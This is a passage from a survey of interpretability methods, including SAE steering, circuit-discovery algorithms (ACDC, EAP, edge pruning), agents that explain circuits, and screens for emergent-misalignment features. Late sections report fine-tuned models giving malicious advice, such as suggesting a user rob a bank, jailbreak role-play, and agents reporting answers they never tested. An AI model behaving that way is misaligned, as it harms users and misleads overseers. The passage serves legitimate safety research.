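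Arad and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Few latents scored high on both. To see whether output scores predict successful steering, they steered with each latent on 50 prompts and counted how often tokens from its list appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement.

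Part of the gain came from dropping early layers, since late layers alone averaged about 0.8. The test is also partly circular, because the output score is higher for latents that promote the tokens on their list, and the steering test counts those same tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent check because a language model grades the steered text on whether it is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept. The overall score runs from 0 to 2. SAEs had looked poor in earlier AxBench results. The table includes LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.

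| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench figures. The gain is smaller against their own unfiltered rerun, where selecting latents by output score multiplied the result by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Each concept in the benchmark has only one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept. The filtered average therefore covers an easier set of concepts than the averages for LoRA and prompting.

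Other researchers have found a similar gain. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), selecting latents by output score raised steering scores by 70 to 80% in each of three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.233. Selecting them by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token raised scores even more.

The output score does not identify which latent corresponds to a concept, so a researcher still needs a label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with ones from human-tagged data. They ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through Gemma-2-9B and matched each latent to the user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", that best predicted when it was active. They then dropped latents with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. These latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, but less well than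 prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, which AxBench had not done. Even without the output-score filter, the latents tended to produce the concept on their label, which suggests that poor labels cause much of the trouble with picking latents by label.

For safety work, the output score has a limit that better labels would not remove. It favors latents with characteristic tokens, which suits topics like baseball or hair. But sycophancy and strategic lying can take almost any wording, so a latent that matters for them might score low.

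### Agents that propose and test candidates

Language models can now do some of the work of proposing candidates. Several recent systems begin with an *attribution graph*, which shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from *transcoders*, networks similar to SAEs that learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes. A graph can contain a great many features, and a person normally has to group related ones by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features using their descriptions. On 100 prompts where naming a capital city required an intermediate fact, the model produced a group for that fact 97 times. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had another model flag those worth a person's attention, so a shortlist can come from a broad scan as well as from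 a specific question.

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) starts from a specific question that a user asks in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on a spurious feature, a property that happens to accompany the right answer without determining it. Several agents, none of which needs extra training, then follow the connections through the attribution graph over multiple steps. For each type of task, they have written instructions and some tools, including one for steering transcoder features.

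In one test, the system had to detect spurious features in the circuits behind a probe's predictions. In another, the agents had to recover a secret word from models trained not to reveal it, as in the game of taboo. Tan and colleagues report that Circuit Oracle matched or beat baselines designed for each task. Those baselines did not use the attribution graph, so the comparison can't separate the value of the graph from the value of an agent choosing where to look in it. A fixed rule that followed the strongest connections in the same graph would be a useful further baseline.

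In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower skill on which they could check every answer. Their benchmark contains 84 small transformers that implement known programs, such as counting, sorting or flagging spam words. The agent receives the circuit, 163 components in all, and has to explain what each component does and what task the circuit performs. They left out two IOI circuits in case the agents recalled the published answer.

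The agent HyVE examines a component's activity, proposes a role for it and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It then assigns one of five role tags. Two language models grade its written description from 0 to 1, and the lower grade counts.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description score | Tasks identified | Code that ran |
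|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common tag would score 44%, so the tag results are weaker than they look. The models were more reliable at proposing a component's role than at testing it. In a hand-checked sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans more often missed part of the hypothesis. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rate of coding errors is probably out of date.

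Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An agent can therefore give a correct answer without having tested it, so a user needs to read the record of its experiments.

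The ranking changed on a real model, Llama-3-8B, where the agents were given a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers. Claude described 8 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the small transformers, got 1 right and 7 wrong. It often treated components whose output resembled the answer as causes of it, even when intervening on them had little effect. Khan and colleagues conclude that agents are currently most useful as assistants to researchers, who should not accept a plausible explanation without a successful causal test.

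More freedom to experiment does not always improve an agent's explanations. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that proposed three to five hypotheses in each round and chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. On six published circuits, its explanations matched the human ones about as well as those from a single request that supplied a fixed set of results, although the model may have produced some of the matches by recalling the papers. The agents in this study and in Khan and colleagues' were given the components, so neither study measures how well an agent chooses which parts of a network to test.

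### What a shortlist saves and what it leaves out

A short list of candidates takes few resources to test and is easy to interpret. It also leaves time for several experiments on each component, as in the IOI study. Researchers can then test whether findings from one task apply to the next.

An explanation of this kind can also predict how the model will fail. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit that rejects repeated names should work less well when both names are repeated. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses of the original prompt. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

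The main weakness of a shortlist is that it leaves out whatever nobody thought to test. This is hard to notice, because success on the listed candidates gives little sign that anything is missing. The three name movers passed every test of their role, even though eight unlisted heads could replace them. Testing candidates one at a time can also miss joint effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents in Qwen whose labels concerned philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Those labels would give a researcher no reason to test the three together on a recipe, but suppressing all three replaced the content of a soup recipe and of instructions for changing a tyre with placeholder words. Suppressing any one of them left both texts intact. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount had this effect in 6 of 2,400 completions, compared with 7 of 72 for the three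 latents.

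## Scanning every component and connection

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges by running the model can take hours, so researchers have developed faster ways to estimate each edge's effect, as well as methods that use training to select edges.

### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and removes whatever it can. It cuts an edge by patching in the value from a counterfactual prompt, then measures how far the model's output has moved, using the KL divergence:

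KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

P is the full model's next-token probabilities and Q is the reduced graph's. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. It works for any next-token task because it doesn't require a specified right answer.

The search runs from the output back to the input:

1. Start with every edge in place and order the nodes from last to first.
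2. Take the next node and go through the edges that lead into it, usually from the latest component to the earliest.
3. Cut one edge, run the model on all the prompts and compute the average KL divergence.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat until no edges are left to test.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a model has head A in the first layer and head B in the second, and τ is 0.05. We ignore the direct connection from input to output.

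| Edge tested | KL before | KL after cutting | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | remove |
| A → B | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.64 | keep |
| input → B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | remove |
| input → A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | keep |

The remaining circuit is input → A → B → output. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage, which reached 0.05 here after two removals. Small increases can add up over thousands of removals, so the finished circuit needs its own test.

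The threshold also determines what kinds of component the search finds. On the IOI task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave Conmy and colleagues a circuit with nine heads, all from the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. None of the nine was a negative name mover. These appeared when the threshold fell to about 0.004, along with heads that the IOI study had not reported. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, it did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, because cutting a head that works against the answer improves the logit difference. The order of the edges also changed the results in one task.

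### Estimating every edge from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied Nanda's gradient estimate to edges, a method they call *edge attribution patching* (EAP). Let z be the vector that an edge carries on the original prompt, z′ its value on the counterfactual prompt, and L the metric as a function of that vector. Patching the edge changes the metric by L(z′) − L(z). A Taylor expansion around z gives

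L(z′) = L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ½ (z′ − z)ᵀ H (z′ − z) + …

The gradient ∇L(z) is the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of the vector, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. EAP keeps only the gradient term:

score = (z′ − z) · ∇L(z)

Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 1.5) on the counterfactual, and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.4, −0.2). The score is (−2 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.9, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.9.

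In a transformer, a component's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so the gradient at that input can be computed once and used for all of them. One forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives every z′, and one forward and one backward pass on the original prompt give every z and every gradient. The researcher then ranks all 32,000 edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top edges as desired.

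EAP's estimates for individual edges can be poor. In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated only weakly with real patching effects (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by about a factor of two. In one of the worst cases, they moved the edge gradually from its original value to the counterfactual one. The effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting slope overestimated it. EAP still recovered published circuits about as well as ACDC or better, which suggests using it to choose which edges to test rather than to measure their effects. Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps.

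EAP does not work with KL divergence. Before any patching, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

### When the gradient is flat

Other metrics have the same problem wherever small changes no longer affect the output. Suppose the metric is min(z, 1), which rises with z until it reaches 1 and then stays there. If z is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the metric is flat at z = 2, so the EAP score is 0.

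Attention heads are often saturated. A head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token will barely react to a small change in its query, although a full patch might redirect it to another token. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two causes of false negatives. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. The other cause is that a component's positive and negative effects can nearly cancel. To disrupt the cancellation, *AtP* randomly drops parts of the gradient during the backward pass. It also suggests patching random groups of low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effects could be.

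Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, take the gradient at several points between the two prompts and average the results. Their method is EAP with *integrated gradients*, or EAP-IG:

score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(blend k), for k = 1 to m

Blend k is a weighted average of the two prompts' token vectors, with weight k/m on the original and 1 − k/m on the counterfactual. If m = 5 and z changes linearly with the input, z in the example above takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients at these values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer.

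Since the blending happens at the input, each run still gives a gradient for every edge. Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. KL divergence also becomes usable, because it has a nonzero gradient on a blended input. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores always correlated better with real patching than EAP's did, although the errors were not consistently smaller. The benefit came from ranking the few most important edges correctly. In a task on subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low. Many of the heads it selected had no inputs, and once Hanna and colleagues removed those heads, its circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty.

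Another repair is to estimate the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network. The curvature at the patched neuron was almost unrelated to the curvature that mattered (a correlation of 0.04), and correcting with the local value made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the second-order term through the whole network and use it to define a reliability score:

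reliability score = |½ (z′ − z)ᵀ H (z′ − z)| / |EAP score|

A value far below 1 means the estimate is probably sound. If the value is near 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. They suggest screening every component with attribution patching, then correcting only those with high values. For large changes, they split the path into steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting is essential in the flat example because the second derivative at z = 2 is also zero. It is less clear whether the method uses less compute than direct testing. As defined, the score needs a separate second-derivative calculation for every component, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, whereas patching that component takes one forward pass.

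### Learning a mask over the edges

ACDC and EAP judge edges one by one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all of them together by optimisation. They freeze the model and give each edge a trainable mask between 0 and 1. If y is a component's output in the current run and y′ its output on the counterfactual prompt, the input to component i becomes

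input to i = Σ [mask × y + (1 − mask) × y′], summed over all earlier components

A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, 0 cuts it, and 0.7 passes on a mixture. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to minimise

loss = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also adjust during training to keep s close to t. Noise pushes most masks towards 0 or 1, and a cut-off such as 0.5 rounds the rest to one or the other. Bhaskar and colleagues had to add a second set of masks that switch off whole components, because it was hard to reach very small circuits with edge masks alone.

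The method needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of inputs, so the program must store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running sum. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 processors to search CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3.88 million edges, for circuits that evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit had 1,041 edges with instructions in the prompt, and it had 1,464 with worked examples. Both circuits came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy, and they shared 653 edges. Testing edges one at a time in a model this size could take millions of runs.

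Some newer scans combine these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry that initialized edge pruning with EAP-IG scores so that edge pruning, the slower method, converged sooner. Another entry resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples.

### What the scans cost

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using a single H100.

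| Method | Work required | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | up to one forward pass per edge, about 32,000 | 5.2 hours | not run |
| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | a fixed number of training steps | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

The passes in the table are for one batch of prompts, so ACDC and EAP take longer as the dataset grows. ACDC's time roughly doubled when the number of prompts rose from 200 to 400. Edge pruning used the same number of training steps for every dataset size, which made it the fastest of the three on the largest dataset.

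ACDC often needs fewer runs than there are edges, presumably because it can skip the edges leading into a component that has lost all its outgoing edges and so no longer matters. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes for each of ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. But researchers usually try several thresholds, and each one needs a new search. EAP scores every edge once, and researchers can then use those scores to select circuits of any size.

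### Backups and other joint effects

More compute does not help when the test gives the wrong result. Suppose heads A and B each supply the right name, and either one is enough. Their outputs, a and b, are each 1 on the original prompt and 0 when that head is ablated, and the behaviour score is min(1, a + b).

| Ablated | Behaviour score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | – |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
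| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

A scan that ablates one head at a time gives both heads a score of 0, even though the behaviour depends entirely on the pair. EAP gives the same result because the metric is flat at a + b = 2. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two heads, while a scan that scored components by their gradients found neither. ACDC's circuit still reproduces the behaviour, so a faithfulness test would not reveal the missing head. Edge pruning is also likely to drop one head, since its loss rewards smaller circuits.

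EAP-IG does better on this example. Blending the input weakens both heads together, so the metric starts to change once a + b drops below 1. With five steps, each head scores −0.4, while their joint effect is −1. In a real model the two heads may not weaken at the same rate, so this improvement is not guaranteed.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general relation:

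joint effect = sum of the single effects + sum of the interaction terms

In the example this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. Every pair of parts has its own interaction term, as does every group of three and so on, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs. The interaction terms can be large. Ablating all 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but ablating every head in the model lowered it by only 3.68.

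Comparing the two directions of patching takes little compute and can warn of interactions, since without them both directions should rank the heads alike. For singular and plural verbs, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.92 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the IOI correlation with unrelated names dropped to 0.15.

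Each ranking underrates some heads, so neither is the correct one. Breaking heads in the original run gives the backup name movers low scores. Restoring heads in the counterfactual run gives almost no score to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, which matter only when other heads are active. A large disagreement between the rankings is therefore a reason to test heads in groups. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that in the IOI circuit, arrangements where either input suffices usually connected functions in nearby layers. This suggests looking for a known head's backups in the layers around it.

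### Scoring sets of heads: *Slaying the Hydra*

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) designed a scan around these joint effects. It patches heads in sets and holds possible backups fixed.

Suppose that head B in the example is inactive until A fails. Ablating A then switches B on, and the score stays at 1. If the researcher ablates A while holding B at its original, inactive value, the score falls to 0, which reveals A's role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a component held at its original value a *witness*. In the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the name movers as a group a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Averaging over many choices of witnesses reversed the order, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. If both heads are active from the start, as in the earlier table, holding B at its original value doesn't reveal A's role, and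 the two must be patched together.

There are far too many sets to test, so a training procedure called JuntaLearner looks for the sets worth testing. Each head has an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to be drawn. In each round, the procedure:

1. draws several sets of k heads, adding random noise so that low-ranked heads sometimes get in;
2. patches all the heads in a set together, with or without witnesses, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears;
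3. adjusts the numbers so that heads from damaging sets become more likely to be drawn.

The sets start large to catch effects that need several heads, then shrink as training proceeds to separate the important heads from the rest. The final ranking comes from the adjustments recorded during training.

Besides faithfulness, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used two measures of the damage from removing a circuit:

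kill = fall in performance after patching the circuit / fall after patching all the heads

net = kill on the target task − average kill on the other tasks

They cap kill on the target at 1 and count any improvement on another task as 0. A circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on four others would have a net score of 0.75. A circuit with a low net score contains general-purpose heads, so it would be a poor target for anyone trying to disable one behaviour. To summarise a ranking, they average each measure over circuits of different sizes, giving more weight to small ones.

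The tests covered five tasks on each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison included MAttr, another learned ranking, which is trained by patching everything outside the circuit. The patching, EAP and EAP-IG rows use signed scores to rank heads, which worked better here than using absolute values.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
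| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching each head alone | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than patching each head alone. The first row looks stronger partly because Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked, for each task and measure, the setting that scored highest on that measure. Joint effects therefore seem to have hurt the simple scan less on these tasks than the IOI example would suggest. Comparing versions of JuntaLearner gives better evidence for scoring sets, since starting with large sets beat training on single heads in every comparison on all three models. Witnesses helped less. Holding all eligible heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it raised net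 scores but worsened the other two measures.

JuntaLearner is faster than patching on large models because the amount of training it needs does not depend on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching. The main experiments covered only attention heads. Since the procedure favours sets whose removal damages the behaviour, it will tend to rank negative heads low, so finding those heads requires another scan.

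### Carrying experience from one scan to the next

All these scans start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka trained a single search procedure on many behaviours to see whether it would work on new ones. The procedure is a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, that removes edges from GPT-2 small step by step. At each step it can stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or cut every remaining edge leading out of one component. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. The network's inputs apply to any task, such as an edge's EAP-IG score, the layers it connects and whether it leads into a query, a key or a value, so the network can learn general rules about which edges are safe to cut.

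The full graph was too large for this, so Khadka first used EAP-IG to select 3,000 edges. Training covered twelve behaviours, made up of four versions each of IOI, the end year of a war and Python documentation. Khadka then tried the procedure on seven new behaviours, first unchanged and then after brief extra training on each. The table gives the number of edges in each circuit, with faithfulness in brackets.

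| New behaviour | Unchanged | After extra training | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 390 (0.99) | 67 (0.94) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 (0.94) | 163 (0.91) |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 (0.96) | 103 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 (0.92) | 108 (0.93) |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 (0.94) | 155 (0.92) |
| Capital of a country | 753 | 650 (0.89) | 113 (0.72) |
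| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 (0.93) | 217 (0.94) |

Something did transfer, because procedures that started from scratch on the same seven behaviours trained for more than twice as long and still returned circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. The trained procedure also did more than copy the EAP-IG ranking. Between 30 and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka checked.

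The unchanged procedure also kept 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had linked to six of these behaviours. This overlap is limited evidence for the procedure, because circuits with hundreds of edges, chosen from a list that EAP-IG had already filtered, would probably include many of those components anyway.

The trained procedure is less useful in practice than ACDC, which found smaller circuits for all seven new behaviours, although for capital cities ACDC never reached a faithfulness of 0.9. Running the trained procedure takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC. But the extra training adds about 40,000 passes for each behaviour, and the original training took about 600,000. Without the extra training, faithfulness was below 0.9 for four of the seven behaviours.

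The EAP-IG filter also limits what the procedure can find, because the search considers only the 3,000 edges that the filter keeps. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit for it required a starting list of about 16,000 edges.

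## Screening large sets of features for safety-relevant behaviour

A large SAE dictionary has millions of latents, and testing each one causally would require sampling and grading many answers. Researchers therefore screen in stages. They first rank every latent by a method that takes little compute, then steer with or ablate the top ones, and interpret those that change the behaviour. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used this procedure to narrow 2.1 million latents to ten.

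### From 2.1 million latents to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Earlier work had shown that OpenAI's GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

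To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its activations before and after fine-tuning, an approach called *model diffing*. Their SAE covered the residual stream at the middle layer. The screen had four steps:

1. Run 44 test questions through the original model and nine misaligned ones. Rank all 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
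2. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000, adding a vector 0.4 times as large as a typical activation. Keep the 40 latents that produce the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, try 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and use the highest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten latents that then produce the most misalignment.
4. Steer the misaligned models away from each of the ten, and read the passages that activate it.

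The ranking makes the later steps feasible. Even with one answer per question, steering with 1,000 latents means grading 44,000 answers, and steering with all 2.1 million would mean grading about 92 million.

Incoherent answers are replaced with fresh samples when misalignment is scored, so without the incoherence limit, a model badly damaged by steering could score high on the few answers that still made sense. Setting the steering strength separately for each latent also makes the comparison fairer, since a strength that barely affects the model's output with one latent may ruin it with another.

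Wang and colleagues refer to each latent by its rank in the first step. The ten they kept ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. None of the nine latents that had risen most was among them, and a cut-off at 100 would have excluded six of the ten. The ten were selected as the strongest of the 1,000 rather than by a fixed test, so 10 in 1,000 is not a hit rate.

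Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those with instructions to play an unrestricted character. Most of the other nine latents involve sarcasm or fiction. Wang and colleagues think the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice, along with the rest of their behaviour.

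The rise in latent 10's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. That result is partly circular, because the latents had been ranked using nine of the misaligned models. The data-mixing experiments are better evidence that the latent could serve as a warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The latent was a poor indicator of misalignment in another group of models, which were fine-tuned on text written by people. Some of these gave misaligned answers, often alongside incoherent ones, but latent 10 was not very active in them.

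### Latents that fall

Ranking latents by how much their activation increases leaves out every latent that fine-tuning suppresses. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reran the screen on the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. The latent with the largest fall responds to explanatory, instructional text and to the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. No other latent in that group worked as well.

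The results also depended on whether the test was to repair a misaligned model or to make an aligned one misbehave. Many of the suppressed latents that best repaired the misaligned models had little effect when OpenAI steered the original model away from them. The first screen, which tested whether latents could make an aligned model misbehave, would probably have rejected them even if they had ranked high enough to be tested. One of the ten strongest latents ranked 950th, so other strong ones may fall below the cut-off at 1,000.

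### Where human judgement enters

The ranking applies the same criterion to every latent, but people choose that criterion and define success. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 using a written rubric, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The rubric counts suggesting a clearly illegal act as misaligned, but not wanting power if the question invited it and the answer involves no harm. Obviously satirical answers go in a separate category, but harmful answers cannot, even if the model seems to be joking. Many of the top latents relate to sarcasm, so a different rule for satire could have changed which ones were kept. Wang and colleagues also read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model before calling it misaligned.

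A single score can hide differences between latents. On a broader set of questions, steering with latent 10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for satire did increase factual errors. Defining misalignment as giving false information would therefore have produced a different list of latents.

The screen also benefited from test questions already known to bring out the behaviour. To check how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the test questions. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. Four others ranked in the top 1,000, and two did not. An auditor with the training data can therefore get a useful shortlist before knowing what to look for, but still needs a behaviour to grade in the steering step.

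*Interpretation* takes the most judgement. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) is a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with SAEs of 131,072 latents. It ranked each layer's latents by how closely their directions matched the average change in activation, and kept the top 200 per layer. The researcher then settled on one layer in each model and chose ten latents by hand, with help from automatic labels, relevance ratings by Claude and a steering test.

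The ten Llama latents included one for evil characters and one for psychological manipulation. Removing the chosen ten from a single layer significantly reduced misaligned answers in each model and kept the text coherent. A control that removed ten other latents from the same shortlist would make this result more convincing. The post acknowledges that a latent could pass the steering test just by making the model prefer option A, because the test used multiple-choice questions.

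The shortlists were fairly stable. Across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, 145 of the top 200 latents for Llama were the same, including all ten chosen latents. For Qwen, 158 were the same, but only five of the ten chosen latents appeared in all three runs. Unexpectedly, many of the misalignment latents also became more active in the control model, which was trained on good medical advice, though the increase was smaller. A rise in activation is therefore weak evidence that a latent causes bad behaviour.

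### Ranking by attribution

Fine-tuning changes many things at once. A model that learns to give bad health advice may also change its tone, the length of its answers and how often it mentions medicine. The activations of latents for these traits can rise sharply without affecting whether an answer is malicious. A latent that later layers don't use to produce the behaviour isn't a cause of it, however much its activation changes.

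Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed this by ranking latents on their estimated effect. They took prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected one answer of each kind. For a latent with direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

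Here a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The loss falls as the answer becomes more probable, so −(g · d) measures how much a small step along d would raise the answer's log-probability. The other factor measures how active the direction is compared with its average. Their product is a first-order estimate, as in attribution patching, of how much the answer's log-probability would fall if the direction returned to its average level.

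They averaged this over the tokens of the prompt, subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one, and averaged again over all the pairs. Since both answers follow the same prompt, the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Latent | Activity above average | Effect of a push on the bad answer | Effect of a push on the good answer | Attribution difference |
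|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

If fine-tuning had raised both latents from their average levels, ranking by activation change would put A first, whereas ranking by attribution puts B first because A promotes both answers equally.

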